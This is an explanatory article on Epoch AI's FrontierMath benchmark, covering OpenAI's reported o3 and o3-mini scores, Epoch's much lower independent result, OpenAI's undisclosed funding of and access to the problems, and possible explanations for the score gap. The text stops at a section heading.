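# Epoch AI's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3-mini on the FrontierMath benchmark

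## FrontierMath and the o3 announcement, November to December 2024

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, built to measure how well AI models do mathematics. In January 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its small model o3-mini had solved over 32% of the problems. In March, Epoch published its own test, in which the same model solved 11%. Outsiders cannot see most of the problems, so they could not run the test themselves and had only these two results, which differed by a factor of three and came from the model's seller and the test's builder.

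### The problems and how a script grades them

Epoch announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, when older mathematics tests had become nearly useless for comparing the top models, which scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two standard collections of school and competition problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes several hundred original problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had recently finished his doctorate and joined that September, according to Scientific American. The problems had to be new and unpublished. Language models learn from a large part of the internet, as Galois' *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics* points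 out, so they may answer a published problem correctly from memory alone.

Epoch sorts the problems into three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly the level of a very strong undergraduate or an Olympiad contestant, Tier 2 requires graduate training, and Tier 3 requires research experience in the relevant field. Glazer explained the ratings in a thread that Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* summarises. Epoch estimates how much background knowledge a problem requires, how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and how many more to compute the answer. In the version of 26 November 2024 (the November 2024 set), 25% of the problems were Tier 1, 50% were Tier 2 and 25% were Tier 3. By the version of 28 February 2025, the mix was 20%, 40% and 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*.

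This spread in difficulty is easy to miss because the best-known descriptions of FrontierMath concern its hardest problems. Epoch had shown research-level problems to the Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers. Tao called them "extremely challenging", and Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at. Readers who apply those remarks to the whole benchmark would overestimate how hard it is to score 25%, since a model could in principle do so by solving only Tier 1 problems.

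Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. The answer is usually a whole number, but sometimes a matrix or a symbolic expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One of the five sample problems that Epoch released with solutions is titled "Finding a prime for p-adic continuity of a recurrence-defined integer sequence". A recurrence is a rule that computes each term of a sequence from the terms before it. For a prime p, two whole numbers are p-adically close when a high power of p divides their difference, and a sequence is p-adically continuous if its terms are close in this sense whenever their positions are.

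For example, suppose a sequence starts at 1 and each term is 6 times the previous one. With p = 5, positions 0 and 5 differ by 5, and their terms, 1 and 7,776, differ by 7,775, a multiple of 25. Positions 0 and 25 count as closer because they differ by a higher power of 5, and their terms differ by a multiple of 125. This sequence is continuous for the prime 5. A sequence that starts at 1 and doubles at each step is not. Its term at position 5 is 32, which differs from 1 by 31, and the terms at positions 25, 125 and all higher powers of 5 also never differ from 1 by a multiple of 5. In the FrontierMath problem, the solver is given the sequence and has to find a suitable prime. This requires understanding how the recurrence behaves for different primes, but the solver submits only a whole number, without a proof.

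Grading is mechanical. Under the procedure in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns its answer, which earns one point if correct and none otherwise. This is inexpensive and prevents lenient marking, but nobody checks the reasoning, so the benchmark depends on answers that are hard to guess. Besiroglu and colleagues call the problems "guessproof". The answers are large numbers or complicated objects, and reviewers check that someone has less than a 1% chance of being right without doing the mathematics.

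It is less certain how well this worked in practice. One contributor of problems wrote in a comment on the 2025 post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are, and that another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had admitted he hadn't fully taken the requirement into account. The problems also contained mistakes. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20, but Epoch's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems. A public sample problem, on a conjecture of Emil Artin about prime numbers, contained a formula that made no sense as written. The error stood for four months before the post's author reported it, after reading for five minutes, which suggests that few mathematicians had studied the samples closely enough to judge how hard the benchmark was.

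For the launch, Epoch tested six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gave them ample time to think and a Python environment where they could run code, see the results and try again. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

### Effort, scaffolds and attempts

A score on such a test depends on both the model and the conditions of the run, and by late 2024 those conditions had come to matter a great deal because of reasoning models. These are language models trained, by rewarding successful outputs, to write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers using o3-mini can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. At higher effort, the model writes more working and usually gives better answers. Both disputed scores from 2025 are for o3-mini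 (high).

A scaffold is the software around a model. It sets the prompt, supplies tools such as Python, limits how much text the model may produce and determines how the model submits an answer. The choice of scaffold can change a model's score substantially. According to OpenAI's release notes, o3-mini (high) scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software-engineering tasks, with an open-source scaffold called Agentless, and 61% with an internal OpenAI scaffold built to get the most out of the model.

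Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or by running it many times on the same question. According to a summary post titled *o3*, OpenAI's larger model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times the compute.

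Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. In remarks collected in *o3, Oh My*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch put o1-preview and similar models at about 2% for pass@1 and about 6% for pass@8. If such a model had the same 2% chance of solving every problem on each independent attempt, its pass@8 would be 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. The much lower actual figure suggests that the models could sometimes solve a small group of problems but could not solve most of the benchmark even with repeated attempts.

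Pass@1 allows one submitted answer per problem but does not limit the computation used to produce it. A developer can run a model a hundred times on a problem and submit the most common answer. This is still a legitimate single submission, because the system picks its answer without knowing which is correct, but the result is a poor guide to what a user would get from one ordinary query.

### The announcement of 20 December 2024

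OpenAI presented o3 and o3-mini on a livestream on 20 December, the last of twelve daily product events. It did not release either model that day, and at first it gave outside safety researchers access only to o3-mini. Willison (2024), who covered the stream in *Live blog*, identifies the presenter of the results as Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice-president of research. Chen went through results on coding, competition mathematics and science questions, and said o3 was close to the maximum score on many of these tests. He then turned to FrontierMath, which he described as the hardest mathematical benchmark available.

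OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0%. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the score as a record the same day. The first public acknowledgement that OpenAI had helped pay for the benchmark also came that day, according to The Decoder's later article, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Chen qualified the score, saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test time settings", according to Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine-made transcript of the stream. Later reports, such as Gülen (2025), give the phrase as "aggressive test-time compute settings". The longer version probably reflects what he meant, because he had used nearly those words a few minutes earlier about a programming contest. It is unclear from either version how long the model reasoned, how many times it ran or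 how it chose between its answers.

The chart also showed a second, lower result that Chen did not mention. The bar for o3 had two shades, with 25.2% at the top of the lighter part. *o3* read the darker part as about 7% and took it to be the result of one ordinary attempt, the figure most comparable to the old record of 2%. The stream supports that reading, because the OpenAI researcher Hongyu Ren told viewers that the solid bars were pass@1 when he showed o3-mini's results on another mathematics test. Nobody explained the shading on the FrontierMath chart, so observers guessed. *o3* suggested that OpenAI had generated something like 128 answers per problem and submitted the most common one. Second Thoughts understood the two shades as six attempts and a thousand, the numbers from ARC-AGI.

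The size of the advance depends on which bar is used. A rise from 2% to 25.2% is more than twelvefold, while a rise from 2% to 7% is three- or fourfold. The smaller rise is still large for three months' work, and 7% is in line with the roughly 10% that Epoch measured when it tested the released o3 in April 2025. On this reading, most of the headline score came from computation that few users would pay for.

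### First reactions

Most people reacted to the higher number. Besiroglu described it as 25.2% at pass@1, which dispelled the suspicion that OpenAI had counted a problem as solved if any one of many submissions was right. He had forecast that AI would reach 25% by the end of 2025, with an 80% interval of 14% to 60%, so the result came about a year early. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called it the result that excited him most. Within a day of the announcement, Besiroglu and Glazer were recruiting mathematicians for a Tier 4, for which small teams would spend six weeks developing problems harder than any in the existing set.

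Some of the excitement cooled after Glazer publicly described the tiers. *o3*, which had introduced FrontierMath as a set of "really hard math problems", was corrected to say that most of them were easier than its author had thought. Glazer also said that of the problems Epoch had seen models solve, about 40% were Tier 1, 50% Tier 2 and 10% Tier 3. Since Tiers 1 and 3 each made up a quarter of the November 2024 set, a Tier 1 problem was about four times as likely to have been solved as a Tier 3 problem. He added that most of the Tier 3 solutions and many of the Tier 2 solutions came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". His remarks were about models in general, not o3's run specifically, but they give a reason to doubt that a model that correctly answered a research-level problem had done research-level mathematics.

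Glazer's first response had been much less guarded. The day after the announcement, a former Olympiad silver medallist, who wrote *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, asked him about the score. Glazer said he was shocked, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win a gold medal. The inference was natural enough, because if the easiest quarter of FrontierMath is about as hard as the Olympiad, a model that solves a quarter of the whole set, including some problems well above that level, ought to be able to solve six Olympiad problems.

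The weak point is that Olympiad contestants have to write proofs. Markers read every step and give very little credit for a correct final number without an argument. In March 2025, after OpenAI had reported a 32% FrontierMath score for o3-mini (high), the same author wrote that the model could not, to his knowledge, solve any recent IMO problem. On Hungarian school competitions, it did somewhat worse than he had done in ninth grade. He had tested it only through the ordinary chat interface, with a few tries per problem, so part of the shortfall may come from giving the model less time. He put more weight on the form of the questions because, in his experience of selecting competition problems, it is surprisingly hard to write one that ends in a number and still demands the creativity of a good proof problem.

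Before o3 appeared, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had said that AI had had little effect on the mathematical community, though people could see its potential. Buzzard, who also cared about proofs, called the answers he saw language models give in December 2024 to problems from the Putnam, the North American undergraduate competition, "abysmal". He contrasted them with the respectable IMO score that Google DeepMind had achieved earlier that year with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and saw this as a reason to build such a checker into the system. Other models later fulfilled Glazer's Olympiad forecast. In July 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), several of them solved five of that year's six problems.

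## OpenAI's funding and access become public, January 2025

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed that day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that OpenAI owned the problems or who could see the answers. Those facts became public a month later.

### How the arrangement came out

Epoch had agreed not to reveal OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only in time for the o3 announcement. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper therefore did not acknowledge OpenAI. The fifth, which went online about seven hours before the livestream, added a sentence thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The sentence did not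 specify whether that support was money, advice or free computing, or mention that OpenAI had the problems.

By 19 January 2025, an Epoch contractor writing as meemi had published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* (meemi, 2025) on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. Meemi wrote that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's connection to the benchmark. Meemi also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, that is, to check versions of a model during development. Meemi knew of no agreement that stopped OpenAI from training on them.

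In a reply under the post, Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions", but wrote that it had verbally agreed with Epoch not to use them for training. He called the secrecy a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. A formal clarification appeared no later than 24 January, the date of an archived copy that the economist Paul Romer linked to a few days later in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

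### The terms

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owns them. It has their statements and solutions, except for a holdout set, for which it gets only the statements. Epoch may test any developer's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written consent to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was separate and verbal.

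In January, Epoch was still finalising the holdout set and planned to include 50 problems. In a post on 12 March 2025, it gave the number as 53 and said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, funded its evaluation work. OpenAI had therefore paid for the problems but not for Epoch's work running models on them.

The holdout set is easy to confuse with the February 2025 set, the 290 problems on which Epoch ran o3-mini. Epoch calls those 290 problems "private" because it has not published them, but OpenAI has the solutions to most of them.

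Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has published how much OpenAI paid for the problems. Epoch's *Funders* gives dollar amounts for most of its large grants but none for its work with OpenAI. One LessWrong reader estimated a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. The reader assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times the number OpenAI commissioned, so the upper end is probably too high. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot, and OpenAI later commissioned a further, harder set of problems.

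### What contributors did not know

Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them into Overleaf or Colab, two online services for writing papers and running code. Many contributors took these precautions to mean that no AI company would see their work. The Decoder reported that the agreements covered only the confidentiality of the problems, so they did not stop anyone from discussing who was funding the benchmark.

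Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known, according to TechCrunch. Six is a small share of the more than 60 contributors, and those who spoke to Hong may have been unhappier than the rest. Still, nobody at Epoch disputed that many contributors had not been told.

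Some commenters on LessWrong argued that contributors had thought they were building a warning system for dangerous AI, but had instead given a leading developer a target to work towards. Meemi objected that people often accept less pay from a non-profit funded mostly by charitable grants than they would for a job commissioned by OpenAI.

Besiroglu conceded this complaint almost entirely. He wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, but had not done so systematically and had never named the lab. He pointed to the contract, which had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. In a clarification a few days later, Epoch acknowledged that the agreement had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, though not which one. The contract therefore doesn't explain why many of them were not told that an AI company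 was involved.

Epoch AI said it would contact the contributors individually and tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started. It now lists its work with OpenAI publicly, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data.

Kevin Buzzard felt misled by how Epoch had described the benchmark's difficulty, a complaint that earlier disclosure of the funding would not have resolved. He had told the journal *Science* that if AI could get anywhere on the dataset, it was "game over for mathematicians". In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), a discussion among users of the proof checker Lean, he wrote that Epoch and OpenAI's "publicity stunt" had tricked him into saying so. Jason Rute, an AI researcher who thought critics were being much too hard on Epoch, agreed with him on this point because about a quarter of the problems were only Tier 1.

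### How access can help without training

OpenAI's rivals could not see the problems. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, said OpenAI should disclose how much of a competitive advantage it had received and whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. A company can benefit indirectly from having a test's answers even if it keeps a promise not to train on the test.

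During training, a developer saves copies of its model, called checkpoints, at intervals. If it has the problems and a grading script, it can run every checkpoint on the test, keep the best one and drop the training methods that do not raise the score. It can compare scaffolds in the same way. A developer that does this uses the FrontierMath solutions to decide which system to build and show the public, even though it never trains the model on them.

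Some of the resulting gain may come from methods that work better on hard mathematics, and the rest is luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 scaffolds on 180 problems, the size of the November 2024 set, and each would solve 10% of them on average. Chance would typically shift each score by √(0.1 × 0.9 / 180), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the scaffolds' luck is independent, the best of the 20 would score about 14% on average, although it is no better than the others. In practice, the scaffolds would tend to solve the same problems, so the effect would be smaller.

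OpenAI's rivals can get a FrontierMath score only through Epoch. In 2025, xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its model Grok 4. Such an evaluation shows a company how good its finished model is, but a developer with its own copy of the test can run it hundreds of times during development. Several commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* considered this repeated testing the most valuable part of the deal, more useful than training on the problems would be.

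*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, suggested that OpenAI could have used the problems to check a process reward model. Some reasoning systems may rely on such a model to grade each step of an argument and steer the main model towards promising lines. Its grading is hard to check on difficult mathematics, so a few hundred new problems with expert solutions would be very useful. The post did not claim that OpenAI had done this, only that the verbal agreement did not rule it out.

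OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese responded with a claim that went further than the agreement, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". If so, OpenAI did not use the data to select checkpoints either, and meemi accepted that the report about validation would then have been wrong. The dates partly support McAleese's claim. Work on the benchmark seems to have begun around September 2024 and OpenAI presented o3 in December, which left little time to use the benchmark to guide the model's development. But his statement covered only models that already existed, and it is unclear whether he would have counted choosing a scaffold for the announcement as development.

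Besiroglu argued that labs benefit greatly from a test their models have not been trained on. A company that trains on the answers can no longer use the test to measure its own progress. This is a good reason to think OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the test, but a weaker reason to think it avoided tuning against it, since a developer can do that for some time before the scores become useless.

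Many readers wanted the promise in writing, and one offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the benchmark replied that a written promise would not be much reassurance, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it and developers often train on test data without noticing. The best argument for a written promise was that OpenAI would face more legal risk if it broke the promise and a whistleblower exposed it.

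### A score that nobody outside had checked

OpenAI ran the o3 test itself. Epoch took no part in it, or in OpenAI's later test of o3-mini, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. On Reddit in January, Glazer gave his personal opinion that the score was "legit", meaning that OpenAI had not trained on the dataset, and that the company had "no incentive to lie" about its internal results. He added that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had done its own evaluation.

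Epoch planned to do this with the holdout set. Glazer said that it would choose the problems at random from a larger batch, and that OpenAI would have no prior exposure to them. "This will be airtight", he wrote, in a comment quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*. Random selection makes the withheld problems about as hard as the others, so if a model did far better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held, there would be reason to suspect that it had learned the answers.

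Epoch's statements about the holdout set were not fully consistent. Besiroglu's reply to meemi read as if the set already existed, while Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. Besiroglu had said in December that the set was independently funded, but under the terms published in January, OpenAI owned the holdout problems too and would receive the problem statements.

Romer thought that last term made the holdout set a sham. He argued that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could hire others to do the same, or pay the original writers for their solutions. He also rejected Glazer's view of the incentives, arguing that in a winner-take-all market, a company only has to sustain a lie until it is too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

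Romer was right that withholding the solutions is a much weaker protection than withholding the problems, since OpenAI could easily afford to pay for fifty solutions. His objection applies less to the model that OpenAI showed in December, because OpenAI had finished that test before the holdout set was complete. Epoch could also have protected a later test by running it before handing over the problem statements. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently, but Epoch tested the released model that April and published a score far below the one OpenAI had advertised. OpenAI already had most of the problems in that test, so it was not the airtight check Glazer had promised, but it does show that Epoch was free to publish an unwelcome score.

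The holdout set is also too small to reliably detect a slight advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 53 problems will typically vary by about six percentage points by chance. Comparing its scores on the holdout set and the other problems would show if it had memorised most of the answers, but could easily miss an advantage of a few points.

Rute thought the suspicion was out of proportion. He wrote in *Open open benchmarks* that mathematicians had loosely trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train on public tests such as MATH, and he saw no reason to stop because OpenAI had early access to FrontierMath. He expected the results to more or less hold up, partly because of a holdout set that OpenAI had "never seen", though Epoch had not promised that much by then. Joseph Myers, replying in the same discussion, preferred tests that use each problem only once and keep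 it from model developers until then.

Glazer later moved towards a similar idea in a comment on LessWrong. He doubted that keeping FrontierMath private was worth the roundabout work of explaining its results to people who could not see the problems. He suggested that a future project might collect 30 new problems in a month, test every model on them immediately and then publish them.

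## OpenAI reports 32% and Epoch measures 11%, January to March 2025

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after meemi's post about FrontierMath's funding. Anyone could try the model in ChatGPT, and selected developers could use it through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model. Epoch itself could now run one of the models from the December livestream.

### OpenAI's launch figures

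OpenAI published two sets of FrontierMath results for o3-mini (high). A chart showed the model's results without tools or a calculator. Glazer reports that it solved no more than 10% of the problems in a single attempt, and *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* gives a figure of 20% with eight attempts at each. The second set appeared only in the text below the chart. When OpenAI prompted the model to use a Python tool, it solved over 32% of the problems "on the first attempt", including more than 28% of those in Tier 3. OpenAI called these numbers "provisional".

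The words "on the first attempt" make this a pass@1 score, which does not show how much computation went into each answer. OpenAI also did not say which scaffold it had used, which FrontierMath problems it had tested, or how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model could use on each one. Without those details, nobody could repeat the test, even with access to the problems.

The same announcement was more specific about other tests. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave the number of tasks (477) and separate scores for two scaffolds. For AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it marked which scores came from a majority vote over 64 samples. A need for brevity is therefore an unlikely explanation for the missing FrontierMath details, though OpenAI may have taken less care over a result it considered provisional.

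Epoch later said that OpenAI's figures were based on the November 2024 set. About 45 of the set's 180 problems were in Tier 3, so the two Python scores correspond to roughly 58 correct answers, including about 13 in Tier 3.

### Epoch's run

Epoch tested the released model through the public API and published the result in March. It used Inspect, a library for evaluating language models, and wrote its own FrontierMath program on top of it. Epoch has published code that it describes as the same as, or extremely close to, what it ran. It left the system prompt empty, so the model received no standing instructions before the question, and kept the API's default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

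For each problem, the program sent o3-mini the question and a description of what the model could do. The model could reason, write Python code, read what the code printed and try again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the current wording of the prompt, which advises the model to plan first and check its answer before submitting. Each piece of code may run for 30 seconds and must define its variables again, because nothing carries over from earlier pieces. The model can use Python's standard library and eight others, including SymPy and the graph library NetworkX. When it is ready, it submits its answer for the usual all-or-nothing grading.

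The current prompt also sets a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, but o3-mini's limit was most likely 100,000. In October 2025, seven months after the o3-mini run, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave that figure as the budget of Epoch's usual scaffold and announced that Epoch would raise it.

Under the current rules, input and output tokens both count towards the limit, so the instructions and the results of Python code use up part of it. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message. If Epoch applied the same proportion to o3-mini's smaller limit, the model had to answer once it reached 66,000.

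Epoch ran o3-mini on the February 2025 set, which has 290 problems: the 300 in Tiers 1 to 3, minus ten that Epoch had made public. The model solved 11% of them, or about 32. Outsiders can read Epoch's logs only for the ten public problems, so they can see how the test works but not what o3-mini wrote on the problems that produced its score.

Epoch's runs can contain mistakes. In October 2025, it disclosed that a bug had caused it to run GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, at medium effort instead of high. Correcting this raised the score from 25% to 27%. Epoch reported the bug only for GPT-5, and a two-point error would be small compared with the 21-point gap between the two o3-mini scores.

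### How far apart the scores are

The table lists the published results for o3-mini (high).

| Source | Tools | Attempts per problem | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Python | 1 | November 2024 set, 180 problems | over 32% |
| OpenAI | Python | 1 | Tier 3 of the November 2024 set, about 45 problems | more than 28% |
| OpenAI | None | 1 | November 2024 set, 180 problems | 10% or less |
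| OpenAI | None | 8 | November 2024 set, 180 problems | 20% |
| Epoch AI | Python | 1 | February 2025 set, 290 problems | 11% |

OpenAI and Epoch both gave o3-mini access to Python, so a difference in access does not explain the gap. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which republishes Epoch's results, notes that they measure mathematical ability with computational tools, "not just pen-and-paper reasoning". Yet Epoch's score with Python is close to OpenAI's score without it, which was 10% or less. If Python alone had raised OpenAI's score to 32%, Epoch's run should have shown most of the same improvement.

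The two Python tools may still have differed. OpenAI did not say how long the model's code could run or which libraries it could use, and a calculation that takes ten minutes cannot finish under a 30-second limit.

Chance almost certainly does not explain the gap either. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score, the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 290), or about 1.8 percentage points, for Epoch's result and √(0.32 × 0.68 / 180), or about 3.5 points, for OpenAI's. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 3.9 points. The 21-point gap is more than five times that. The calculation does not rule out a difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems.

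A score on the ten public problems would be much less informative, because a result of 40% would mean only four correct answers, with a standard error of about 15 points.

Errors in FrontierMath's problems are a poor explanation for the threefold difference, because OpenAI and Epoch AI both used the benchmark before Epoch corrected it in June 2026. The errors may have caused correct answers from o3-mini to be marked wrong.

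Epoch had seen smaller disagreements before. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while Epoch's sixteen runs averaged 55%. Epoch attributed the difference to test settings, but said the exact cause is hard to find because developers often do not publish their prompts or temperatures.

The two tests also differed in how scores varied by tier. By the approximate counts above, o3-mini solved 29% of the Tier 3 problems in OpenAI's run and 33% of the others, even though the others included all the undergraduate-level problems. Epoch found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI's two scores may be close partly by chance, since a score on 45 problems has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points.

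### What the scores say about mathematical ability

David Matolcsi, the former Olympiad medallist who wrote *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, noticed the difference between the tiers and concluded that he could infer very little from FrontierMath scores about how good a mathematician the model was. He guessed that a model that does about equally well on Olympiad-level and research-level problems matches neither a bright school student nor a researcher. He suspected that a similar share of the problems at each level needed few ideas, and that o3-mini had solved those.

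He then imagined that the next model scored 60%. It might have advanced by one school year in writing proofs, or it might have solved all the easy problems and started to reason like a researcher. He could not have told which without trying the model himself.

Matolcsi had tested o3-mini on Hungarian school problems, most of them from KöMaL, a monthly competition. The model solved about 40% of the problems worth five points and very few of those worth six. In one five-point problem, a grasshopper jumps around the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once. The question is whether it can also jump each positive whole-number distance exactly once.

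The grasshopper can reach every number and use every jump length. To reach a number it has missed, it jumps to a very large number and then back to the missing one, so that both jumps have new lengths. To use a length it has missed, it jumps far out and makes a jump of that length there. By alternating between these two moves and always choosing the smallest missing number or length, it eventually covers them all. o3-mini got the answer wrong every time Matolcsi asked.

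A FrontierMath contributor replied that this problem was easy and that he had written training material on the method himself. He argued that nobody could predict which problems a model would solve, even among routine ones. His argument supports Matolcsi's doubts about what a score means. His reply also makes the grasshopper problem weaker evidence that o3-mini lacked creativity, because a student who knows the method needs little creativity to solve it.

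Better evidence on proofs came later that month. Within hours of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, experts graded solutions to its problems written by o3-mini and several other leading models, and no model earned more than 5% of the marks.

Glazer replied to Matolcsi in the comments that Epoch did not know exactly what the higher OpenAI scores represented, but was "pretty sure" that no publicly available way of using o3-mini would reach them. He also had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring run, which recorded the model's working before it answered. They were extremely long and showed o3-mini carrying on a kind of dialogue with itself, doing "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and going back until it found a solution it was confident in.

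This surprised Matolcsi, because in the chat interface the model had seemed unable to tell its own plausible but false arguments from good ones. He added Glazer's account to his post and accepted that much longer reasoning helped more than he had expected. He still wanted OpenAI to report results on the IMO or a similar contest instead of a benchmark he could not see.

The reply weakens one part of Matolcsi's case, because his experiments tested a model with far less time to reason than the one that scored 32%. They cannot show how OpenAI's version would have done on the same problems. His objection to questions with numerical answers still applies, since a system that catches more mistakes while calculating a number may still be unable to write a complete proof. Glazer had not finished analysing the traces and planned to ask the people who wrote the problems for their opinions. So far, he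 had ruled out only that the publicly available model could "crush" Olympiad problems, which in December he had expected o3 to do.

### A comparison with human teams

To compare the models' scores with human performance, Epoch held a competition at MIT and published the results in May 2025. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not ask an AI model for help. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. o4-mini, the successor to o3-mini, solved five problems (22%) at medium effort, less than one problem more than the average team.

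The 23 problems were unrepresentative of the benchmark. Epoch had chosen ones that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants' specialities, and 70% of them were in Tier 3, compared with 40% of the full set. Without adjusting for this, Epoch's 11% for o3-mini is below the average team's score and OpenAI's 32% is well above it.

When Epoch AI adjusted the results to the full benchmark's mix of tiers, the average team's score rose to about 30%. The same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, nearly twice the 19% it scored when Epoch ran it on the full benchmark. Epoch suspected that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most in those tiers, which would make the human teams' adjusted score too high as well.

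## Why the scores differ: the explanations tested, 2025 to 2026

When Epoch published its result, it suggested three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold or more test-time compute, or the two sets of problems might have differed. Critics added a fourth, that OpenAI had benefited from owning the problems and holding most of the solutions. These explanations overlap, because a powerful scaffold often works by using more compute, and OpenAI could have used its copy of the problems to develop such a scaffold.

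### Different problems

According to Epoch AI, research-level (Tier 3) problems made up 25% of the November 2024 set, on which OpenAI based its score, and 40% of the February 2025 set. OpenAI's figures suggest that this difference had little effect. If o3-mini solved 32% of all the problems and 28% of those in Tier 3, it solved about 33% of the rest. With the newer mix, its score would be 0.6 × 33.3% + 0.4 × 28%, or about 31%. Any difference between its Tier 1 and Tier 2 scores doesn't affect this estimate, because both sets had two Tier 2 problems for every Tier 1 problem.

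Epoch's results by tier looked different from OpenAI's, but whatever the results by tier, the new mix of problems could have lowered o3-mini's score by at most a fifth, from 32% to about 26%. That drop would occur if o3-mini had solved no Tier 3 problems, because the shares of Tiers 1 and 2 each shrank by a fifth between the two versions.

The newer problems could also have been harder than older ones in the same tier. A version history on the Systems Analysis wiki lists FrontierMath collections of 119, 147, 180, 197 and finally 300 problems. This suggests that Epoch kept the old problems and added new ones, although it may have removed a few.

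If all 180 older problems had stayed in the test, a model that solved the same 58 or so as in OpenAI's run and failed every newer one would have scored 58 out of 290, or 20%. Epoch left out the ten public problems. If all ten were among the 58, the score would have been 48 out of 290, or about 17%. But o3-mini solved only about 32 problems in Epoch's run. For the change in problems alone to explain that count, Epoch would have had to discard another 16 that the model had solved in OpenAI's run, and the model would have had to fail all of the more than 100 new ones.

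Harder problems may therefore explain some of the gap but almost certainly not all of it. Epoch could estimate their effect more precisely by counting how many of its 32 correct answers came from the older problems.

OpenAI's results also show that a gap this large can arise on the same problems. On the November 2024 set, o3-mini scored 10% or less in a single attempt without tools, and over 32% with Python and any other help OpenAI gave it.

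### Scaffold and test-time compute

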